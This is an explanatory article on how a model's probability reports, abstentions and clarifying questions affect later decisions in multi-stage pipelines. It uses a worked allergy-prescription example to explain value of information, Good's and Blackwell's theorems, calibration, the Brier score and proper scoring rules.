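# How a model's reports of its own uncertainty affect later decisions, and when it should abstain or ask

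## Decision pipelines and the Bayesian terms needed to describe them

A *decision pipeline* is a decision process in stages, each of which uses what earlier stages passed to it. A stage may be a machine-learning model, an ordinary program or a person. In a clinic, for example, one program might read patients' records and another might choose what to prescribe. A stage's *report* is what it passes on. This can be a plain answer, a probability, several candidates with weights, a question, or an *abstention*, which is a deliberate refusal to answer. Any later stage that acts on the report is a *downstream stage*.

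A downstream stage usually lacks the evidence that the earlier stage had. If the record was hard to read and the report omits that fact, the prescribing program cannot recover it. Bayesian decision theory, the mathematical account of choosing under incomplete knowledge, makes it possible to calculate how much such an omission worsens later decisions.

### Two pipelines

Self-driving software commonly has four components: perception, prediction, planning and control (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*). Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. The planner receives those predicted paths, map data and the car's location (*End-to-End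 Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, 2026), and chooses a path for the car. Control then steers and brakes.

A self-driving car's perception module could pass on the single word "cyclist", or "cyclist 60%, pedestrian 35%, something else 5%". According to Shah and colleagues, most self-driving vehicles don't capture this kind of uncertainty, even when some of their modules give highly uncertain outputs.

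A fatal crash in 2018 shows why later decisions need to account for uncertainty in perception. An Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle. Investigators at the NTSB, the US transport-safety board, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, but the car did not slow down. The system tracked her until the crash without correctly predicting her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and its design relied on the human operator, who was also a stage in the pipeline, to take over. The operator had been looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash.

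Some cars don't have these separate stages. The survey *To New Beginnings* (2025) contrasts modular software with end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into a plan and sometimes into control commands.

The other example is a language-model agent, meaning a text-producing model that also calls tools and acts on the results. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that must write a Python function from a plain-language description. One part searches for relevant examples, another writes candidate code, a safety checker looks for dangerous passages, and a test runner executes the code.

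An agent like this works in a loop. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) models it as a chain of actions, observations and stored states. The agent acts, perhaps by querying a database, then observes the result and adds both to a log, which it uses to choose its next action. The paper's example is a flight-booking agent that must decide whether to finalise a reservation or first ask about dates, budget and layovers. If it guesses the date wrong early on, the guess stays in the log and affects every later turn.

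### States, actions and losses

Describing any of these decisions requires a list of *states*, a list of *actions* and a *loss* for each combination of the two. A state is a way the world might be that the decision-maker does not control. An action is something the decision-maker can do. The loss is a number for how bad the result of taking that action in that state is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The entry gives each outcome a utility, which measures how good it is. A loss measures how much worse an outcome is than the best one, which here is staying dry with nothing to carry. The entry's utilities give a loss of 5 for carrying the umbrella in any weather and a loss of 10 for getting wet.

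The *expected loss* of an action is its average loss over the states, with each state weighted by its probability:

expected loss of action a = sum over states s of P(s) × loss(a, s)

Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Taking it has an expected loss of 5, so the walker should take it.

The entry then changes the utilities but keeps the outcomes in the same order of preference. Carrying the umbrella now has a loss of 4 and getting soaked a loss of 6. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 3.6, which is less than 4, so the advice reverses even though the forecast is the same. The right action depends on both the probabilities and the size of the losses, which often come from different stages of a pipeline.

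### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The *prior* is the set of probabilities held before a piece of evidence arrives. The *likelihood* is the probability of seeing that evidence in each possible state. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities held after updating on the evidence by Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the update as assigning zero probability to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scaling up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one.

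Take the code-writing assistant, with invented numbers. Of every 100 functions that it drafts, 60 would pass all the tests and 40 would fail, so the prior for a pass is 60%. The safety checker raises a warning on 10% of the functions that would pass and on 50% of those that would fail. Now a warning appears. It would appear on 6 of the 60 good functions and on 20 of the 40 bad ones. The 74 functions without a warning drop out, and 6 of the remaining 26 are good:

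P(pass | warning) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 23%

The absence of a warning is also evidence. It leaves 54 good functions and 20 bad ones, which raises the posterior probability of a pass to 54/74, about 73%. Either posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

Bayes' rule does not determine the starting probability, here 60%. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting probabilities, while objective Bayesians want them to be free of bias, which they take to mean roughly even unless there is a reason for them to differ. Pipeline builders who keep records have a more practical option. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest starting from historical frequencies or expert defaults and learning the likelihoods from logs of past cases with known outcomes.

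### Missing knowledge, chance and unclear requests

A probability of 50% can arise in different ways. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that, for a fair coin, no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction of heads than 50%. If a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, and nothing favours one over the other, the probability of heads is also 50%, but one look at the coin would show how it will land.

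The fair coin's uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning it is due to chance and would remain even for a perfect model with the same inputs. The trick coin's uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning more information or a better model could remove it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Latin *alea*, for the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, for knowledge.

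A standard formula separates them, using entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. A 50–50 split has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has none. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give it in this form:

total entropy = average entropy within each candidate model + information that the outcome would give about which model is right

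The middle term is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the last term is the epistemic part. The fair coin has one candidate model, with an entropy of one bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. The trick coin has two candidate models, "always heads" and "always tails", each with zero entropy, so the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic.

The formula is hard to apply to language models. Lin and colleagues note that a deployed model is a single set of weights. With only one candidate, the epistemic term is zero, so the formula attributes all the uncertainty to chance, including any that comes from ignorance. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object more generally, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, that with finite data the terms only estimate the reducible and irreducible parts of the uncertainty, and that the estimates can be far off.

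Unclear requests fit neither description well. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The date depends on the country, which the user didn't name, so even a model that had memorized every release date would be unable to pick one. The paper cites a 2020 count that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries.

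*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request leaves open which problem the user means, as when "the Friday flight" could be on either of two Fridays. An underspecified request states the problem clearly but omits a fact needed to solve it, such as the patient's weight in a question about a dose. Ambiguity tends to be visible in the wording, but a missing fact is not, and a model can assume a value without saying so. Guessing what an ambiguous query means also hides an assumption, and *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) warns that such guesses can carry errors into later decisions.

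The remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty. If knowledge is missing, Lin and colleagues recommend retrieving it or deferring to someone else. If the request is unclear, the remedy is to ask the user, because searching won't reveal which Friday they meant. If the outcome is pure chance, neither step helps, and the remaining option is to pick the action with the lowest expected loss at the given odds, as the walker does with the umbrella. A reported probability of 50% fits all of these situations, so a downstream stage that receives only that number has no basis for choosing whether to search, ask or go ahead.

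Lin and colleagues classify the uncertainty from unclear requests as aleatoric, while Kirchhof and colleagues regard it as neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic. For a pipeline, it makes sense to separate this uncertainty from the kind that can't be reduced, such as the outcome of a fair coin toss, because a quick clarifying question can often resolve an unclear request.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance also depends on the available inputs. A coin toss becomes more predictable once someone has measured the coin's physical state, according to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters*. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the same idea to conversation. The remaining uncertainty looks irreducible if the agent has only the text so far, but reducible if it can ask another question. The definition of aleatoric uncertainty therefore needs the words "with the same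 inputs".

### Being right, being confident and being justified

Suppose the code-writing model labels a function "99% likely to pass", and the function passes. That one test run cannot show whether the model's confidence was justified, because that depends on how often functions with the same label pass. If only 70 of every 100 pass, 99% was too high, even for the functions that passed. If 99 of every 100 pass, the label was justified, even for the one that failed. This agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

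The *Normative Theories* entry lists several things a probability can stand for, including a person's actual degree of belief and the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Confidence is the actual degree of belief, and it is justified when it matches what the evidence warrants. How accurate it is depends on the outcome. If the function passes, a report of 90% was closer to the truth than a report of 60%.

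Careful calculation later in a pipeline does not correct unjustified confidence from an earlier step. An action is Bayes-optimal if it has the lowest expected loss under the decision-maker's beliefs, and Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that this "says nothing at all about how well our beliefs match reality". A planner can minimise expected loss correctly and still drive into a pedestrian if the probabilities it received were wrong.

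### The running example: an allergy and a prescription

A two-stage pipeline is enough to work out most of what follows. A model reads a patient's record and reports on whether the patient is allergic to a certain drug. A prescribing stage then acts on the report without seeing the record. All the numbers, including the losses, are invented for illustration.

There are two states, allergic and not allergic, and the prescribing stage has three actions: give the drug, give a substitute, or ask first. The drug has a loss of 0 if the patient is not allergic and 100 if they are. The substitute is safe for everyone but always has a loss of 10, for example because it works less well. Asking adds a loss of 2 and, by assumption, always reveals whether the patient is allergic. An allergic patient then gets the substitute, and anyone else gets the drug. Let p be the probability that the patient is allergic.

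| Action | Loss if not allergic | Loss if allergic | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Give the substitute | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask first | 2 | 12 | 2 + 10p |

The last entry follows from the rule for expected loss: 2 × (1 − p) + 12 × p = 2 + 10p.

For 90% of patients, the true chance of allergy given the record is 1%, and for the other 10% it is 40%. Among 1,000 patients, 900 have a reassuring record and 9 of these patients are allergic, while 100 have a worrying record and 40 of these patients are allergic. A perfect reader of the record would reach posteriors of 1% and 40%, but the model's report may differ.

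The uncertainty that remains at 40% is aleatoric for a reader who has only the record, since reading the same pages more carefully or skillfully would not reduce it, but it is epistemic for the pipeline as a whole, which can remove it by asking a question that costs 2.

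## Why a probability is worth more to the next stage than an answer

The prescribing stage in the allergy example can choose a treatment without settling whether the patient is allergic. If we ignore the option of asking, the drug has an expected loss of 100p, where p is the probability of allergy, and the substitute has a loss of 10. The substitute is therefore better whenever p is above 10%. A patient with a 40% probability of allergy should get the substitute, even though the most likely answer is "not allergic".

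Weather forecasters use the same rule. Suppose protecting against frost costs C, and frost without protection causes a loss of L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise protecting whenever the forecast probability exceeds C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, a 15% chance of frost justifies protecting, even though the most likely outcome is no frost.

The prescriber needs a probability because the model that reads the record usually has no information about what the prescriber stands to lose. If it did, it could compare the losses itself and just pass on "give the substitute". But the same report may also go to someone prescribing a different drug with a much worse substitute, and prices and treatments change after developers have finished the model. The most likely answer is in effect a recommendation for a user with a 50% threshold, for whom a missed allergy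 and a false alarm are equally bad, and few users of an allergy report are in that position.

The argument depends on three premises: the next stage chooses among actions, the best action varies with the probability and not only with the most likely answer, and the reporting stage lacks full information about the later losses.

### The same knowledge, reported in two ways

Of the 1,000 patients, 900 have a 1% chance of allergy and 100 have a 40% chance. Both probabilities are below 50%, so a model that passes on only its most likely answer labels everyone "not allergic". It is right about 951 patients, an accuracy of 95.1%, and no other way of labelling the same records would be more accurate on average. The prescribing stage so gives everyone the drug. Each of the 49 allergic patients adds a loss of 100, for a total of 4,900, or 4.9 per patient.

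A prescriber that knew the label was always the same and so used the overall allergy rate of 4.9% would do no better. That rate is below the 10% threshold, so the prescriber would still give everyone the drug.

If the model passes on its probabilities instead, the 900 patients at 1% get the drug, and the 9 who are allergic add a loss of 900. The 100 patients at 40% get the substitute, which adds a loss of 1,000. The total loss is 1,900, or 1.9 per patient. The model has no new information about any patient, but the number of allergic patients who receive the drug falls from 49 to 9. However, 60 patients who would have tolerated the drug get the less effective substitute.

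The saving is an example of the *value of information*, which Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define as the largest reduction in expected loss that a signal makes possible:

value of a report = lowest expected loss without it − lowest expected loss with it

The value of the information is 4.9 − 1.9 = 3.0 for the probabilities and 4.9 − 4.9 = 0 for the label. If the prescriber knew for certain who was allergic, only those 49 patients would get the substitute, and the loss would be 0.49 per patient. The value of perfect information, which is the most that any information could provide, is therefore 4.9 − 0.49 = 4.41. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes this value as the loss from having to decide before the state of the world is known. The probabilities recover about two thirds of it.

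A report's value also depends on what its user already knows. A report's *marginal value*, as Amin and colleagues call it, is how much it reduces loss beyond what the user's existing knowledge does. This can be far above or below the report's value on its own. A summary of an X-ray may be useful to a layperson but nearly worthless to a radiologist who has just studied the image.

### Why free information cannot raise the expected loss

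In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good showed that if a decision-maker can look at evidence before acting without spending time, money or other resources, looking first has an expected utility at least as high as acting straight away. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less.

Others had reached the result before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the result to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954, and Good acknowledged the influence of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 textbook on statistical decisions.

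In terms of losses, the theorem is this inequality:

average over reports of (the lowest expected loss given each report) ≤ the lowest expected loss of any single action used for all reports

A decision-maker who sees the model's report before acting can choose a different action for each report, while one who doesn't see it must choose a single action for all of them. The first can always choose the same action every time, so being able to choose separately cannot lower their expected utility. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* states this in terms of utility: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

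The proof by convexity shows the size of the gain. If we plot each action's expected loss against p, the drug gives a straight line rising from 0 to 100, and the substitute gives a flat line at 10. A good decision-maker chooses the action with the lower expected loss, so the lowest achievable expected loss is 100p up to p = 10% and 10 from there on. The minimum of any number of straight lines can bend only downwards, so the utility curve, which is the same curve turned upside down, is convex.

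A report replaces the prior of 4.9% with a posterior of either 1% or 40%. Weighted by how often they occur, the posteriors average to the prior: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. The lowest loss is 1 at a probability of 1% and 10 at a probability of 40%. A straight line between those two points on the loss curve has a height of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 at 4.9%, which is the expected loss with the report. The curve has a height of 4.9 there, which is the loss without the report. The difference, 3.0, is the value of the information. This value is never negative, because the curve bends only downwards and the line therefore can't pass above it.

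Skyrms says in *The Value of Knowledge* that Ramsey drew essentially this diagram in the 1920s. The diagram isn't specific to allergies. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem has a convex curve of this kind, and that every such curve belongs to some decision problem.

The diagram also shows that the gain is zero when both posteriors lie on the same straight piece of the curve, because the line joining them runs along the curve and leaves no gap. In general, according to *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024), the gain is strictly positive if there is some chance that the evidence will make the original choice no longer the best one.

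Good's theorem is about averages, and Pettigrew stresses that true evidence can still mislead in a particular case. The 60 patients with a worrying record and no allergy each lose 10 because the prescriber received an accurate report. The 40 allergic patients with a worrying record each gain 90. The net gain is 3,600 − 600 = 3,000, which is the same saving of 3.0 per patient.

### Labels as garbled probabilities

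Good compared having a report with having none, and in 1951 the mathematician David Blackwell proved a theorem for comparing two reports, using the idea of a *garbling*. Report B is a garbling of report A if someone who had only A could produce B by a fixed rule, which may involve randomness but no further observation of the world. The proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes explicit that B adds no information about the true state once A is known.

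Blackwell's theorem states that B is a garbling of A exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B, whatever the prior and losses. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the equivalent condition that any strategy available with B is also available with A.

Reducing a probability to a label is a garbling, because anyone who has the probability can produce the label by writing "allergic" if the probability is above 50% and "not allergic" otherwise. So whatever the losses, a user who handles both correctly can't do better with the label. The label can't be converted back into the probability, because "not allergic" could stand for 1% or 40%. By the same theorem, the probability must therefore be strictly better for at least one decision, such as the prescription.

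If there were only two kinds of record, the tags "reassuring" and "worrying" would serve the prescriber as well as numbers, provided it was told that they meant 1% and 40%. Real records vary much more, and two tags would group together patients whose risks differ.

Passing on a label instead of a probability is especially harmful when pieces of evidence matter only in combination. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A physician and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, and they draw on different evidence. One positive finding raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If each passed on only the most likely answer, both would report "no disease" for every patient, including those with two positive findings, and no later stage could recover the 83.1%.

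*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses Blackwell's theorem to show that any vote among a group of language models is a garbling of the models' combined information. In its experiments, five open models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters each answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. One method of combining their answers was to count votes, and another was to estimate each model's probability for every option, multiply the models' estimates for each option, and pick the option with the highest product.

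Multiplying the corrected probabilities gave higher accuracy than a majority vote on all six benchmarks. In formal logic it reached 73.7%, against 61.9% for the vote, and on the other five it led by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Its lead over the best rival method on each benchmark was only 0.3 to 1.7 points, so other methods, such as debate between the models, could achieve most of the same improvement over a plain vote. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the raw probabilities without correcting them, the gains were only marginal.

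### The expected value of including uncertainty

A prescriber who receives a label may take it as certain. The *expected value of including uncertainty*, or EVIU, measures what that costs. Max Henrion introduced it in a 1982 doctoral thesis on policy analysis:

EVIU = expected loss of the action that would be best if the best guess were certain − expected loss of the action that is best given the probabilities

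Both losses are averages over the real probabilities, so they include the cases that an overconfident plan ignored. *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems* (2020) calls the same idea the expected cost of ignoring uncertainty. In that paper, the planner replaces each uncertain quantity with its expected value, finds the best decision for that single future, and then tests the decision against the full range of futures.

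With the original losses, the EVIU in the allergy example is 4.9 − 1.9 = 3.0. It equals the value of information only because a prescriber with no report would also have given everyone the drug. The two measures differ when the substitute has a different loss. The table shows the expected loss per patient in each case.

| Loss of the substitute | No report | Label taken as certain | Probability | Certain knowledge |
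|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.45 |

If the substitute has a loss of 3, a prescriber who knows only that 4.9% of patients are allergic gives it to everyone, because 4.9% is above the new threshold of 3%. A prescriber who believes the label gives everyone the drug and loses 4.9. Although the label is right 95.1% of the time, this prescriber would be better off without it. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the user gives a report only the weight it deserves. The value of information is 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 and the EVIU is 4.9 − 1.2 = 3.7. The difference of 1.9 is the harm done by trusting the label.

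Palmer and Richardson found the same pattern in real forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They compared its most detailed single forecast with its ensemble, a set of forecasts that can disagree. The share of the ensemble that predicts an event serves as the event's probability. They tested forecasts, made four and six days ahead, of more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours over Europe in the summer of 2014. The ensemble was worth more than the single forecast at every ratio of protection cost to damage. For users with a very low or very high ratio, the single forecast was worth less than knowing only how often such rain falls.

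Part of the ensemble's lead may come from the extra information in its many runs rather than from the form of the report. Palmer and Richardson note that using past errors to attach a spread of probabilities to the single forecast makes it more valuable without any new runs. The ensemble still does better in the medium range, so both the form and the extra information seem to matter.

### Where the argument fails

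A report of probabilities has no value for a decision in which one action is best at every probability the report might contain. If the substitute has a loss of 50, the drug is the better choice at both 1% and 40%, so the probabilities change no prescription. If the substitute has a loss of 0.5, it is better for every patient, and a prescriber who knows the overall allergy rate gains nothing from the individual probabilities. The meteorologist Allan Murphy wrote in 1993 that ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value", in a passage quoted by Brown in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*. These examples show that his claim is too strong as a rule for all users.

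A related exception is a numerical estimate whose loss grows with the square of the error. The best estimate is then the mean, and a user who has the mean gains nothing from knowing the spread around it. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. It depends on the loss, so it can't be assumed when it isn't known how later stages will use the number.

Misreading does more harm than irrelevance. Suppose the prescriber treats any stated risk of allergy, even 1%, as a warning. Everyone gets the substitute, at a loss of 10 per patient, which is about twice the loss with no report. For squared error and some similar losses, Amin and colleagues prove an exact formula:

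actual gain from a report = its marginal value − a penalty for misusing it

The penalty measures how far the user's choices are from the best ones. When it exceeds the marginal value, the report makes decisions worse. One form of misuse is double counting, as when a physician treats an AI recommendation as independent confirmation of their own judgment, although both rest on the same test results.

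*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) finds that the theorem leaves very little room for misreading. The paper covers a broad class of users who distort the correct posterior in the same way whatever report they receive. Within that class, Bayes' rule is the only way of updating for which more information never hurts and always helps in at least one decision. The result concerns what can happen across all possible decisions, so a slightly careless prescriber may still gain from probabilities in most of them. But sending a richer report is safe only if someone has checked what the next stage does with it. The report itself also needs checking, because all of these calculations assume that about 40% of the patients given a 40% probability of allergy really are allergic.

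A longer report also takes computation to produce and attention to read. In the original example, it is worth having as long as that burden is less than 3.0 per patient. When the report changes no prescription, any such burden makes it a waste. Checking something sometimes ruins it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check.

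Good's proof also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because the decision-maker is better informed. In games that assumption often fails. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes a player who moves second and is worse off for seeing the first move. For example, when two drivers approach a narrow bridge, one who sees that the other has committed to driving on will sensibly give way, and the other can exploit that. This tactic works less well against a driver known not to be looking. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) finds that early fact-finding can also hurt someone who relies on messages from an interested party, because the sender may change what it communicates.

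People may change what they report if they learn how a pipeline uses their data. Patients who discover that a worrying allergy record leads to a less effective substitute drug might stop mentioning old reactions. The allergy probabilities would then become less informative for everyone, including a prescriber who interprets them correctly.

### Would a more accurate model make the probabilities unnecessary?

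One objection is that developers could work on making the label right more often instead, and that reports of uncertainty should matter less as models improve. If the model knew who was allergic, nobody would need a probability, and the loss would fall to 0.49.

In the example, every error of the label-only model is a missed allergy. Each one that a better model catches saves 90, because the patient gets the substitute instead of the drug. Raising accuracy by one percentage point means catching 10 more allergic patients per 1,000, which saves 0.9 per patient. Passing on the existing probabilities saves 3.0 per patient with no gain in accuracy. To save as much with labels alone, the model would have to catch 34 of the 49 allergic patients in every 1,000 without a single false alarm, which means an accuracy of 98.5%. It would need new evidence to do that, since 95.1% is the best accuracy the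 existing records allow.

A more accurate model can even lead to worse decisions. Suppose the developers lower the model's cut-off from 50% to 10%, so that it labels all 100 patients with a worrying record "allergic". It is now wrong about 60 of those patients instead of 40, and its overall accuracy drops to 93.1%. Yet the prescriber now gives the right patients the substitute, and the expected loss falls from 4.9 to 1.9. A team that chose between the two versions by accuracy would pick the one with more than twice the loss. However, the lower cut-off works only for this prescriber's losses, and a user with a different threshold would need a different cut-off.

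Once the prescriber has the probabilities, some gains in accuracy no longer improve decisions. A better model might identify 10 of the allergic patients with a worrying record. That would save 0.9 per patient in a pipeline that passes on labels. It would save nothing in a pipeline that passes on probabilities, because those patients were already getting the substitute and the rest of the group, at 33%, still should. Finding the 9 allergic patients among the reassuring records would save 0.81. Developers can therefore also use the probabilities to see where better evidence would improve decisions.

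The objection holds in the limiting case where the model is always correct and the next stage can treat its answers as certain, because there is then no uncertainty to report. But Blackwell's theorem gives no general ranking between a more accurate label based on new evidence and a probability based on the old evidence. When neither is a garbling of the other, the better one depends on the losses. Developers can also have both the new evidence and a probability, since a model that has the evidence can report a probability based on it. The model's label is then a garbling of that probability.

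## When the next stage can act on a reported probability

A prescriber who receives a reported probability of 40% can treat it as correct and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Decision theorists call this a *best response* to the report, and it is a sound policy if the reports are calibrated.

### Calibration and the forecaster who always states the base rate

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every probability q that it reports, the event occurs in a fraction q of the cases with that report:

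P(allergic | report = q) = q, for every q that the model reports

In the allergy example, 40 of the 100 patients with a reported probability of 40% have to be allergic, and so do 9 of the 900 with a reported probability of 1%.

A model can meet this condition without reading the records. If it reports the overall rate of 4.9% for all 1,000 patients, the report matches the outcomes, because 49 of them are allergic. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, uses such a predictor to show that calibration is distinct from informativeness. The prescriber can safely trust the 4.9%, but then gives everyone the drug and loses 4.9 per patient, the same as with no report.

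A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the base rate in advance. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes, even one picked by an adversary who has studied the forecaster's method. A good record of calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, explain why the method has to be random. Otherwise the adversary could predict each forecast and choose a dry day whenever the forecast chance of rain was above 50%, and a rainy day whenever it wasn't.

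What the base-rate forecaster lacks is *resolution*, which measures how far the reports separate cases whose true frequencies differ.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score* covers both properties. It is the average of (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

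If b is the base rate, the uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is the variance of the outcome. Resolution is the average squared distance between b and the true frequency in each group of cases with the same report. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each report and the true frequency in its group. Meteorologists call calibration error "reliability", although a larger value means less reliable reports.

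*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives the derivation in two steps. The first splits the score into the calibration error and the average variance of the outcome within groups of cases that share the same report. The second writes that average variance as the outcome's overall variance minus the part explained by differences between the groups.

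For the 1,000 patients, the uncertainty is 0.049 × 0.951 ≈ 0.0466, whatever the model reports. The base-rate forecaster gets exactly this score because its other two terms are zero. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats this score as the benchmark that a useful forecast should beat. A forecast beats it when its resolution is greater than its calibration error. The accurate model has a resolution of 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.049)² + 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.049)² ≈ 0.0137 and no calibration error, so it scores 0.0466 − 0.0137 = 0.0329.

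### Two ways to distort the 40%

Suppose the model reads the records as well as before but reports 5% for the 100 patients whose risk is 40%. As in the previous section, the prescriber can give the drug or the substitute but can't ask. Both 1% and 5% are below the 10% threshold, so a prescriber who trusts the reports gives everyone the drug. The expected loss is 1.4 per patient judging by the reports, but the actual loss is 4.9.

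A prescriber who tracks outcomes can correct for the inaccurate reports. Of the first 20 patients with a report of 5%, about 8 will turn out to be allergic, where the report implied one. The prescriber can then treat a report of 5% as 40% and give patients with that report the substitute, which brings the loss back to 1.9. Replacing each report with the frequency observed in past cases with the same report is called *recalibration* by the receiver.

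Now suppose the model instead reports 1% for the high-risk patients, the same as for the 900 low-risk patients. Past outcomes show that patients with a reported risk of 1% have an average risk of 4.9%, but that is still below the threshold, so everyone gets the drug and the loss stays at 4.9. More records of outcomes would not help, because nothing in the report separates the two groups.

| Report | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Loss a trusting prescriber expects | Loss if trusting | Loss if recalibrating |
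|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 1% and 40% | 0 | 0.0137 | 0.0329 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4.9% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0466 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 5% in place of 40% | 0.0123 | 0.0137 | 0.0452 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% in place of 40% | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.0481 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The model that reports 1% has about an eighth of the calibration error of the model that reports 5%, but it causes the harm that the prescriber can't repair, so a developer who chose between them by calibration error alone would pick the wrong one.

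*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) examines whether a perfectly calibrated predictor is always better to deploy than a miscalibrated one. The allergy example shows that it isn't, even for a user who never recalibrates. If the substitute has a loss of 3, which puts the threshold at 3%, a prescriber who trusts the reports of 1% and 5% treats both groups correctly, for a loss of 1.2 per patient. With the calibrated report of 4.9% for everyone, the loss is 3.0 per patient.

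The receiver needs outcome data to recalibrate a model's probabilities, and this data can be hard to get. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a hospital may be unable to follow up all its patients. The prescriber's own choices also limit the data, because when a patient gets the substitute, the prescriber never learns whether the drug would have caused a reaction. Once the prescriber starts to read "5%" as 40% and gives those patients the substitute, the evidence for that reading stops coming in. If the developers then update the model and "5%" comes to mean 5%, the prescriber may not notice. Developers who have outcome data can avoid much of this by recalibrating the model before release, which also helps users who have no records of their own.

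### Scoring rules that reward honest reports

A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to each combination of report and outcome. It is *proper* if a forecaster minimizes their expected penalty by reporting their true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a higher expected penalty.

The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes that the risk is 40% and reports q expects this penalty:

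0.4 × (1 − q)² + 0.6 × q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.4)²

The lowest point is at q = 0.4. Reporting 5% instead raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.3625.

Plausible alternatives don't have this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, a forecaster who believes the risk is 40% and reports q has an expected penalty of 0.4 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q = 0.4 + 0.2q. This is lowest at q = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting a risk of zero. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it counts every report below 50% as the same answer and so gives a model no reason to distinguish 1% from 40%.

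*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that Murphy's split of squared error into uncertainty, resolution and calibration error extends to every strictly proper score.

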